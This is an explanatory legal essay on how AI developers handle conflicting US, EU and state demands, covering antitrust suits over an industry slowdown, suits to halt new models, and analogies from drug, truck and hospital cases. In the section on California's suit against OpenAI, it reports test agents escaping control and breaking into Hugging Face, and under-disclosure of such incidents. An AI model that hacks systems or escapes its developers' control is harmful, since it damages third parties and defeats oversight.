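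On November 19, 2026, three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed for the first time, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), that the government had given Apple a notice. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, new British users still cannot turn the setting on.

### Does the EU AI Act conflict with American law?

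As of December 2026, no duty the EU AI Act imposes on developers of general-purpose models appears to truly conflict with American law. Since August 2, 2025, developers that offer such models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the San Francisco developer could owe $60 million.

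Copyright comes closest to a conflict. EU law lets publishers opt out of having their work copied for commercial data mining, while an American court might rule that the same copying is fair use. But fair use permits the copying without requiring it, so a developer can obey both laws by respecting the opt-outs. Under the reasoning of *Hartford Fire*, the laws don't conflict.

Critics of the EU act fairly complain that it can affect what Americans receive, because companies usually train one model for the whole world. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, arguing that it went beyond the act. Ferguson's objection to uniform global policies adds some legal risk. If a developer made its model refuse certain topics worldwide to satisfy European regulators, the FTC might accuse it of deceiving American users. Disclosure could solve the problem,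 as with the FTC's proposed statement on state AI laws, and the EU act does not forbid it. The developer could also limit the refusals to Europe.

Secret information could put American and European law in true conflict. Suppose an American agency classifies the results of its tests on the developer's model, and the Commission then demands every test result the developer holds. The EU act has no general exception for another country's secrecy laws. American law would not automatically override the Commission's demand either, unlike the state's demand for a model's answers about nuclear weapons in the earlier example. The developer could offer its own unclassified tests and ask the agency to share the rest with European officials directly. If both governments refused, the developer would have to withhold the classified results and contest any European fine, because disclosing the results could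 send its employees to prison.

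## Can competition law or a lawsuit forbid what a safety policy calls for?

Competition law can forbid rival AI developers from agreeing on a safety limit, but it does not stop any of them from adopting the same limit alone. A developer that wants to slow down can therefore obey both competition law and its own safety policy, though it may lose customers to rivals that keep going. Some plaintiffs have sued to make developers more cautious. By November 2026, nonprofit groups and two state attorneys general had asked judges to make developers halt new models or change how they build and test them. As of early December, no judge appears to have granted such an order.

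### Why a good motive does not excuse an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements among rivals, such as promises to fix prices or cut output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. A company that loses a private suit normally pays three times the damage it caused, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest cases as crimes.

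In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ethics code's ban on price competition by arguing that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this safety defense without considering whether low bids had that effect. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry that disagrees has to persuade Congress to change the law.

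An agreement to hold back technology can be illegal even if it never mentions prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, which harmed the public, a slowdown in AI is meant to protect it. That difference gives developers only limited help, because in *Professional Engineers* the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that public safety justified an agreement to restrict competition.

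Developers' better argument is that safety is part of a product's quality. Customers care whether a model ignores instructions, so an agreement that made models more reliable could benefit them. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider whether an agreement among universities on financial aid had widened students' choices. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because courts usually count only benefits to competition and buyers, and most people whom an AI-assisted pandemic would kill are not customers. Agreements to reduce these risks may therefore be the hardest to defend in court, even though the safety case for them is strongest, since a company is least able to reduce such risks alone.

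### The subscribers' suit over the slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which sells Grok) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in the federal court for Northern California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

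The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that a slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They allege that the companies agreed to "pace the frontier" (quoted in Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone and that all of them may ask Congress for an exemption.

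The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, but their leaders had already disagreed about the legal risk. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December.

The central question is whether the public statements amounted to an agreement. The plaintiffs' best precedent may be *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A theater chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court held that accepting an invitation to a common plan can be enough to establish a conspiracy. The companies can reply that Amodei proposed no specific limit, so there was nothing definite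 to accept. They can also cite *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which held that similar behavior by rivals does not by itself suggest a conspiracy. The July statement called on the government to support a global effort, and antitrust law generally protects joint requests for government action.

The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement caused a slowdown. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but a spokesperson said the pause followed a court filing by Florida, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

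LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reports that in November a judge of the same federal court let a suit proceed against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron over an alleged conspiracy to restrict the supply of memory chips. That case involves no safety motive, but it suggests that a well-supported claim that companies agreed to restrain themselves can survive a motion to dismiss.

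### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Public discussion of limits continued after the suit. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text (lower is better), as a shared measure. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safeguards improve, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The two wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

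Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures on pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, companies can easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

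The two OpenAI proposals carry different legal risks. In Kaplan's account of Pachocki's idea, labs would "individually" adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree. If the San Francisco developer from the earlier examples reads the published figures and chooses a limit for its own reasons, it has made no agreement. If it tells a rival, "We will stop at this level if you do," it has made an offer, and the rival's acceptance could be illegal.

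Sharing information creates a similar risk. Publishing figures on past models is fairly safe, but privately exchanging plans for the next model is much riskier, because each company could use them to check that the other was holding back.

### Lawful ways to cooperate on safety

Acting alone is the safest route legally. Anthropic has published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A developer can also write a capability limit into its safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow. Acting alone has a commercial drawback, because a developer's caution does not slow its rivals.

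Standards bodies let competitors work together on matters such as how to test a model or isolate it from the internet. Courts tolerate this when the process relies on expertise and is fair to outsiders. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipe, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers' conduct was not immune from antitrust law. A test standard that big developers wrote to exclude small ones would face the same objection. A standard that capped everyone's capabilities would look more like an output limit than a test.

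Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000 the department cleared an electric power research group's plan for companies to exchange cybersecurity information. A similar letter could cover reports of models escaping their test environments. But the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

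The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits the liability of members that notify the government in time to actual damages instead of triple damages. Developers could use the act to study methods of monitoring models together. It would not protect an agreement to slow down development, because it excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information.

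An agreed slowdown therefore needs an antitrust exemption from Congress to be reasonably safe legally. In 2015 Congress passed a temporary one for companies that share information about cyber threats. A broader exemption looks unlikely soon. According to Huamani, Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies collaborate this way, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

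The Defense Production Act already offers a narrower exemption. The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a threat to national defense, and companies that follow it gain a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. This route works only if the administration wants a slowdown. Even then, an American exemption would not bind the European Commission, and EU competition law expressly covers agreements to limit technical development.

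### The nonprofits' suit to halt new models

On November 12, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

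The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
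- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The claim about hacking is the easiest to connect to existing law, because unauthorized access to computers is already a crime. No statute prohibits a company from developing superintelligence, so the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that doing so is unfair or a nuisance. They must also show that they lost money or property, and they say they diverted resources from other work to address the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

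The plaintiffs' strongest evidence is the executives' own statements, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The companies' strongest reply is that a trial judge should not decide whether a national industry may develop its next products. No defendant had responded in court by November 13, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

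Three of the companies that the nonprofits sued for refusing to stop are also defendants in the subscribers' suit for agreeing to slow down. Both sets of plaintiffs could win without creating a true conflict. A federal judge could forbid an agreement and a state judge could order each company to stop, and a company that stopped to obey the order would not be conspiring with anyone. A settlement is riskier because, if the defendants negotiated a common limit to end the nonprofits' case, the subscribers could attack it as an agreement among rivals. Under *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), settling a lawsuit does not make an anticompetitive bargain immune from antitrust law.

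### The states' suits against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same state court on November 16. The case concerns a July attack in which about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

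Like the nonprofits, Bonta is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He wants court orders to end the alleged practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, restitution and the surrender of profits. He describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information.

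OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found. It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Bonta's case is stronger than the nonprofits' because it concerns an attack that happened and statements a court can compare with the facts. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. Courts elsewhere have been more skeptical. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid nuisance judgment in 2021, partly because it thought regulating lawful products was the legislature's job.

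The attack on Hugging Face began as a cybersecurity evaluation, so a safety measure caused the harm. If a judge restricted such tests and OpenAI's safety framework promised them, OpenAI could still obey both by running the tests in a properly isolated environment or by amending the framework, as SB 53 allows. OpenAI's legal duties would conflict only if the judge banned a test that another law required and left no safe way to perform it.

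Florida has gone furthest in seeking a quick order. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and on September 28 asked a state court to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails. The request was still pending in mid-November. The June complaint sought to end the disputed practices "in the State of Florida". A ban on training would also affect work in other states, giving OpenAI a stronger argument that Florida was regulating beyond its borders.

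### A hypothetical state order against a federal contractor

Suppose a California judge orders the San Francisco developer to stop training new models until an outside expert approves its test environment, but the developer has promised a federal agency a new model by June. No court has issued such an order, so any account of how these rules would combine is partly a prediction.

The developer would have to obey the order while it asked for a stay, despite its contract and the administration's preference for rapid AI development. SB 53's exception for federal contracts would not help if the order rested on nuisance or unfair competition law. The developer's best first step would be to ask the judge to exempt the agency's model, or to ask the agency to accept an existing model.

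If both refused, the developer would miss its deadline. The order would be a weak excuse if the judge had issued it because the developer tested its models carelessly.

The federal government would have better ways to challenge the order than the developer would. Federal courts usually may not block state court proceedings, but the Supreme Court has recognized an exception when the United States itself asks them to. The government could argue that the order interferes with its operations. California could answer that federal contractors must generally obey state laws that apply equally to everyone. The outcome might depend on how closely the agency had directed the work. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that military suppliers are not liable under state law for a product's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met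 them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. A developer that chose its own test environment could hardly use that defense.

If the government issued a valid order under the Defense Production Act that required the new model, the developer would have a strong preemption argument against the state order. It should still ask a court to lift the state order before resuming training.

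## How did drug makers, truck makers and hospitals act when regulators disagreed?

Drug makers mostly kept the labels the federal regulator had approved. When injured patients sued, the companies argued that federal law had stopped them from adding a stronger warning. Truck makers signed an agreement with California, but disowned it and sued the state after the federal government turned against it. Idaho's largest hospital group obeyed a state abortion ban and flew patients to other states for emergency care, then sued Idaho's attorney general.

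In all three industries, Congress had passed a statute on the subject and given a federal agency power to enforce it, so the companies could cite a federal duty or decision against the state's demand. An AI developer that objects to a state safety law rarely has a federal duty or decision to cite.

### A drug maker that could have changed its label

In April 2000 a clinic in Vermont injected Diana Levine, a musician, with Phenergan to treat nausea from a migraine. Some of the drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, so doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. The label, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to use a drip instead of injecting the drug directly into a vein. A jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million.

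In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the drug maker Wyeth argued that it could not obey both Vermont law, which demanded a stronger warning, and federal law, which required the approved label. The Supreme Court rejected this defense 6–3. An FDA rule let manufacturers strengthen a warning before getting the agency's approval if they had new information about a risk, which could include a new analysis of old reports. The plaintiff, Levine, had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. Because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, Vermont could hold it responsible for not doing so.

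The Court reasoned that manufacturers know their drugs better than an agency that has to watch 11,000 of them. Justice Alito objected in dissent that a jury sees only the injured patient, while the FDA also considers the patients who benefit. The majority said a company could still win with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but Wyeth had never tried to add one.

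The FDA had also declared in 2006 that lawsuits like Levine's interfered with its work. The Court gave that statement no weight, because it reversed the agency's earlier position and the states had no chance to comment on it. The FTC invited comments on its proposed statement about AI accuracy, so it has avoided the second objection.

### Drug makers that could not change their labels

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder that is often permanent. They sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them adequately. Because a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name version, the manufacturers could only ask the FDA to change both labels.

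In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the manufacturers. Justice Thomas wrote that the test was what a company could do "independently" under federal law. State law required a better label, and asking the FDA for one would not have met that requirement. Two years later, *Bartlett* applied similar reasoning to a generic drug's design.

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the manufacturers had not shown that the FDA would have refused, and so had proved only that compliance might have been impossible. The majority conceded that the result would make little sense to the two women, who could have sued under *Wyeth* if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug.

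### A drug maker that said the regulator had refused

More than 500 people who took Merck's osteoporosis drug, Fosamax, sued the company after suffering unusual thigh bone fractures. Merck had a better argument than Wyeth because it had asked the FDA to approve a warning in 2008. But its draft referred to "stress fractures", which are usually minor, and the FDA refused in 2009, saying that these might not be clearly related to the unusual fractures. The FDA later required a warning, which Merck added in 2011.

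In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court held without dissent that clear evidence requires a manufacturer to show that it "fully informed" the FDA of the reasons for the warning required by state law, and that the FDA replied that it would not approve that warning. The refusal must be an action with legal force, and a judge, not a jury, decides the question. The Court sent the case back, and in 2024 an appeals court ruled for the patients because the FDA could have been rejecting only Merck's wording, rather than any warning at all.

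A brand-name manufacturer has to prove that the regulator refused permission, because it can act before it has permission and only an actual refusal makes compliance impossible. A generic manufacturer does not have to prove a refusal, because it needs permission before it can act.

Most AI developers are in Wyeth's position. Suppose the San Francisco developer from the earlier examples discovers that its model recommends dangerous doses of a common painkiller. No federal agency has approved its release report, so it can add a warning the same day, and it could not tell a court that federal law prevented it from doing so. If a federal office that tests the model under a voluntary agreement emailed to object that a public warning would alarm people, the email would not have the legal force that *Albrecht* requires.

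*PLIVA* would matter if a valid federal regulation forbade a developer to publish some test results without an official's consent. The developer could then argue that it could not independently comply with a state disclosure law, even if it had never asked for consent. It should still ask, because a written refusal covering the exact text the state requires is far better evidence than a guess about what the official would have said.

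### The truck makers' agreement with California

The federal Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. California can do so only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives this ban, and other states may then copy its standards. Between 2021 and 2023, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted three sets of rules for heavy trucks.

| California rule | Main demand | Federal waiver |
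|---|---|---|
| Advanced Clean Trucks | Manufacturers sell a rising share of zero-emission trucks, or buy credits | Granted in April 2023; Congress disapproved it in 2025 |
| Omnibus | Limit on smog-forming nitrogen oxides falls by three-quarters for 2024 models, then further for 2027 models | Granted in January 2025; Congress disapproved it in 2025 |
| Advanced Clean Fleets | All new medium and heavy vehicles are zero-emission from model year 2036 | California withdrew its request in January 2025 |

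Manufacturers complained that California's rules came too quickly and differed too much from federal ones, while the California Air Resources Board (CARB) feared years of lawsuits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California wrote in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025) that the two sides agreed to the Clean Truck Partnership in July 2023 after nine months of talks. CARB listed Cummins, Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Paccar and Volvo among the companies that joined.

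The manufacturers' trade association said that the agreement had won it a single nationwide standard for nitrogen oxides and enough time to prepare. In return, the companies promised to meet the California rules "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the waivers, and not to challenge the rules in court. The agreement contained no penalties.

In early 2025 the EPA sent the waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house cancel a recent agency rule. When the EPA granted the waivers, it had said they were not rules, and Congress's auditors had reached the same view in 2023 about a similar waiver decision. Both houses voted to cancel the waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12. California and ten other states sued the same day, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

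California argues that the act covers only rules, so Congress used a procedure that did not apply. The federal government answers that both houses passed the resolutions and the president signed them, as the Constitution requires of any law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States of America’s Complaint in Intervention* (2026), filed in a related case, adds that the act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it.

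### Contradictory instructions

California told manufacturers in May 2025 that it would keep enforcing the rules even if the president signed the resolutions. A company that sells a truck in the state without CARB's certification risks a penalty of up to $48,788 per vehicle. In June, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies, in their purchasing and incentive decisions, to favor companies that kept complying.

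On August 7 the Justice Department wrote to Daimler, Volvo and International, calling the partnership unlawful and telling them to "immediately cease and desist" from complying with it and with the state rules. Daimler Truck North America's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed with the other three manufacturers on August 11, describes the four companies as "caught in the crossfire" between two governments whose requirements could not be reconciled.

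The truck makers probably did not face a true conflict. The Clean Air Act forbids states to enforce their own emission standards, but it does not forbid a company to build a truck cleaner than federal law requires. The Justice Department named no penalty for ignoring its letter. A manufacturer could have kept certifying its trucks in California without breaking federal law, but this would have been expensive. Daimler estimated its own cost at no less than $3.6 million for the 2026 model year. The companies did not know whether the state could still make them pay that cost. Leaving was unattractive because California and the states that follow its rules account for about a quarter of the national market.

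The truck makers took a greater legal risk by making a joint promise than any one of them would have by complying alone. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) notes that the four manufacturers control about 99 percent of the American heavy-duty market and had signed one document limiting what they would sell. Antitrust law usually tolerates restrictions that a state imposes and supervises. But under what the FTC's staff called the "Dead Hand Provision", the companies had promised to keep these restrictions even if the state lost its authority to impose them. The FTC argued that this would leave only an agreement among competitors to reduce output.

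The day before they sued California, the manufacturers gave the FTC the commitments it wanted. In its letter, Daimler Truck North America (2025) said that the partnership had become unenforceable when the president signed the resolutions. It promised never again to agree with a state to limits on supply or emissions that would still bind it after the state lost its authority, and to report on its compliance every year for seven years. But it kept the right to apply for California's certification on its own. The FTC closed its investigation without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

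### What the courts have decided about the trucks

Two weeks after the lawsuit began, CARB changed its position and said manufacturers could sell trucks in California that met only the federal standards, but it reserved the right to enforce its own rules later if a court restored the waivers. On October 27, it sued the manufacturers for breach of contract and asked a court to make them honor the partnership.

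California seems to have lost part of the case because it sued for breach. On October 31 Judge Dena Coggins barred the state from enforcing the partnership while the litigation continues. She had been inclined to give some weight to the argument that the companies had already abandoned the agreement and faced no harm from it, but the state's suit made the harm concrete. One of the promises California wanted the court to enforce was the 2036 zero-emission rule, which had never had a waiver.

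The judge refused to block the regulations themselves. Manufacturers could already sell federally certified trucks, and she called later penalties "highly speculative" because several court rulings and a decision by CARB would have to come first. In FreightWaves' *Judge blocks CARB’s Clean Truck Partnership enforcement*, CARB said it was pleased the court had rejected most of the manufacturers' claims. The ruling freed the companies from their promise, but they could still face penalties for the trucks they were selling.

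In spring 2026, both sides asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board*. She does not appear to have ruled by early December. In California's own suit over the resolutions, the only significant rulings so far concern which trade groups may take part.

California won a related dispute on September 2, when a federal judge in Washington, D.C., stopped the EPA from sending four other waivers to Congress, one of them approved in 2009. Judge Beryl Howell accused the agency of "Orwellian doublethink" for relabeling waivers as rules while ignoring the consequences, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026). Her order supports California's view of the procedure but does not revive the waivers that Congress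 rejected in 2025, and a court might still treat the resolutions rejecting them as valid law.

A business group sued the agreement's signatories in December 2024. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office also sued manufacturers for signing it, then dropped the case after they disowned it. If a court upholds the agreement, the companies' letters to the FTC may not excuse them from it. In *W.R. Grace*, the Supreme Court made a company pay for breaking one of two conflicting promises because the company had chosen to make both.

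AI developers could make the same mistake. Suppose California asked the five largest developers to sign one document promising to follow SB 53's requirements even if Congress preempted the act. Each signer would be exposed to the FTC's objection, and the promise might be unenforceable anyway. The San Francisco developer could avoid most of the risk by publishing its own safety framework, or by signing a separate commitment that only the state could enforce and that ended if the law behind it was no longer in force.

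The federal government's legal position would be much weaker against SB 53 than against the truck rules. The Clean Air Act expressly forbids states from setting emission standards, so California needed a federal waiver to set its own. SB 53 needs no waiver, so Congress can't block it by withdrawing one with a simple majority. Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Until then, a Justice Department letter telling a developer to stop sending incident reports to California would have no statutory basis.

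### Emergency abortions in Idaho

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986 requires Medicare-funded hospitals with emergency rooms to stabilize patients whose health is in serious danger. Hospitals that refuse can face fines of more than $100,000 per violation, lawsuits from patients and exclusion from Medicare. Idaho's abortion ban, which took effect in August 2022, makes performing most abortions a felony punishable by two to five years in prison. The ban allows abortions to prevent the patient's death, but not to prevent serious harm to her health.

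If a woman's water breaks months too early, an infection might leave her unable to have children before it clearly threatens her life. EMTALA might then require the hospital to offer an abortion, while Idaho might prosecute the doctor who performed it.

The Biden administration sued Idaho over its abortion ban, and in August 2022 Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the ban where it conflicted with EMTALA, the federal emergency care law. The Supreme Court suspended his order in January 2024 and agreed to hear the case. Hospitals then had to choose which law to follow, and St. Luke's Health System obeyed the state's. It told the Court that it had flown six pregnant patients with medical emergencies out of state in the few months after the suspension, compared with one in all of 2023. Justice Kagan wrote in *Moyle v. United States* that the flights happened roughly every other week.

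The flights were probably lawful under both statutes, because EMTALA lets a hospital transfer an unstable patient if a doctor certifies that the benefits outweigh the risks. But the hospitals exposed women to delays in care to protect doctors from prison. A company that avoids a legal conflict by sending the problem elsewhere may likewise be putting its customers at risk to protect itself.

On June 27, 2024, the Court decided that it had taken the case too early, dismissed it and, by six votes to three, restored Judge Winmill's order. Justice Kagan wrote that EMTALA "requires hospitals to provide abortions that Idaho's law prohibits", according to KUNC (2024), but there was no majority for or against that view. Justice Barrett, whose vote was needed for the outcome, thought the two sides' positions had moved closer since the case began.

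Idaho's strongest argument is that there was little or no conflict. EMTALA overrides a state law only where the two "directly" conflict. A Ninth Circuit panel sided with Idaho in 2023, but the full court soon set that ruling aside. According to Courthouse News, the panel reasoned that Congress passed EMTALA to stop hospitals from turning away patients who could not pay, not to prescribe particular treatments. The panel also noted that Idaho's highest court had read the ban's exception to protect a doctor who believes in good faith that an abortion is needed to save the patient's life. That reading narrows the gap between the laws, though it does not help a patient who risks losing an organ but not her life.

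### St. Luke's sues for itself

The federal government's case protected hospitals only as long as the government pursued it. St. Luke's, which had filed a brief supporting the case, expected the incoming Trump administration to drop it. The hospital group sued Idaho's attorney general on January 14, 2025, six days before the inauguration, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *St. Luke's Health System, LTD. v. Labrador*. The Justice Department moved to dismiss its case on March 5, which ended the order protecting hospitals, The Spokesman-Review reported. A temporary order covered the gap until Judge Winmill granted St. Luke's a new injunction on March 20.

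In June 2025 the federal health department also withdrew its 2022 guidance telling hospitals that EMTALA could require abortions. The statute did not change, and patients can still sue under it. Hospitals therefore still had a federal duty of uncertain scope, even though the agency that enforces it had lost interest in doing so.

News From The States reported that the new injunction covers only St. Luke's and its medical staff. St. Luke's runs eight of the 39 Idaho hospitals that accept Medicare, according to JURIST's *US judge grants temporary block on Idaho’s near-total abortion ban* (2025), so the injunction does not protect doctors at the other 31. In August 2026, Judge Winmill granted a broader ruling to an individual doctor, Stacy Seyb, then narrowed it to protect only Seyb. News From The States reported that the Ninth Circuit blocked the narrowed ruling until it could hear arguments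 in September. No court appears to have lifted St. Luke's injunction by early December.

AI developers that hope the Justice Department will defeat state laws face the same risk, because a later administration could drop those cases, as this one dropped the Idaho case. If the San Francisco developer thinks a state law truly conflicts with its federal duties, it should be ready to file its own suit, with evidence like the hospital's count of patients.

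The penalties also explain why St. Luke's put the state law first. The hospital could survive a federal fine, but its doctors faced prison under the state ban. If a developer's staff faced prison under federal secrecy law and their company faced only a civil penalty under a state disclosure law, they would probably obey the secrecy law. For classified information, that would also be legally correct. St. Luke's choice may have been legally wrong, because under Justice Kagan's reading the federal duty overrode Idaho's criminal ban.

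In *Moyle*, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can use payments to a private hospital to override the criminal law of a state that never agreed to the terms. EMTALA applies to private hospitals because they accept Medicare money. Justice Alito argued in dissent that Congress cannot override state criminal law this way. Justice Barrett called the argument difficult and important and left it to the lower courts. If Alito is right, a federal contract that forbids a developer to report incidents would be an even weaker defense against New York's reporting law than EMTALA is against state criminal law, because Congress at least wrote the hospitals' duty into a statute.

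## Can a company rely on an official's promise not to enforce a law?

A company can count on a promise of non-enforcement only while the officials who made it, or others who agree with them, stay in office. The law remains in force, and a later official can often bring a case over what the company did in the meantime. The promise does not bind private plaintiffs or other governments. Courts sometimes protect people who relied on an official's explanation of an unclear law, but they are less likely to protect people who relied on a promise not to enforce a clear one.

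### The TikTok ban

In April 2024 Congress banned app stores and internet hosts from serving TikTok in the United States while its Chinese parent, ByteDance, controlled it. The ban took effect on January 19, 2025. A company that broke it risked a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed the app as a result (*Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*, 2024). TikTok has about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion. ByteDance faced a penalty of up to $500 per affected user if it refused to give users their data.

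The statute let the president delay the ban once, for up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. There were no such agreements when President Trump took office on January 20, three days after the Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). He ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days anyway, then extended the pause to June 19, September 17 and December 16. *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (Trump, 2025), an order signed on September 25, recounts these extensions and moves the end to January 23, 2026, 120 days after its signing.

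The orders also told the department never to penalize anyone for what they did during a pause, even after it ended. But a later president can revoke an executive order, and the September order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

### How Apple, Google and Oracle acted

Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores when the ban began, and the cloud companies Oracle and Akamai stopped hosting it. According to Lawfare, a legal analysis site, Oracle and Akamai restored service later that day, reportedly after the Trump campaign assured them they would face no liability. Trump was not yet president, so he had no power over enforcement. The maximum penalty depends on the number of users rather than the number of days, so every 10 million people who opened the app that evening could have added $50 billion to it.

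Apple and Google waited for further assurances before restoring TikTok to their app stores. On January 30 the acting attorney general wrote to them that they had committed no violation and could continue to serve TikTok. After both companies replied, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent each a second letter on February 11. The letter, included in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), said that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over the ban through April 5. Both companies restored the app on February 13, as OPB's *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (2025) reported.

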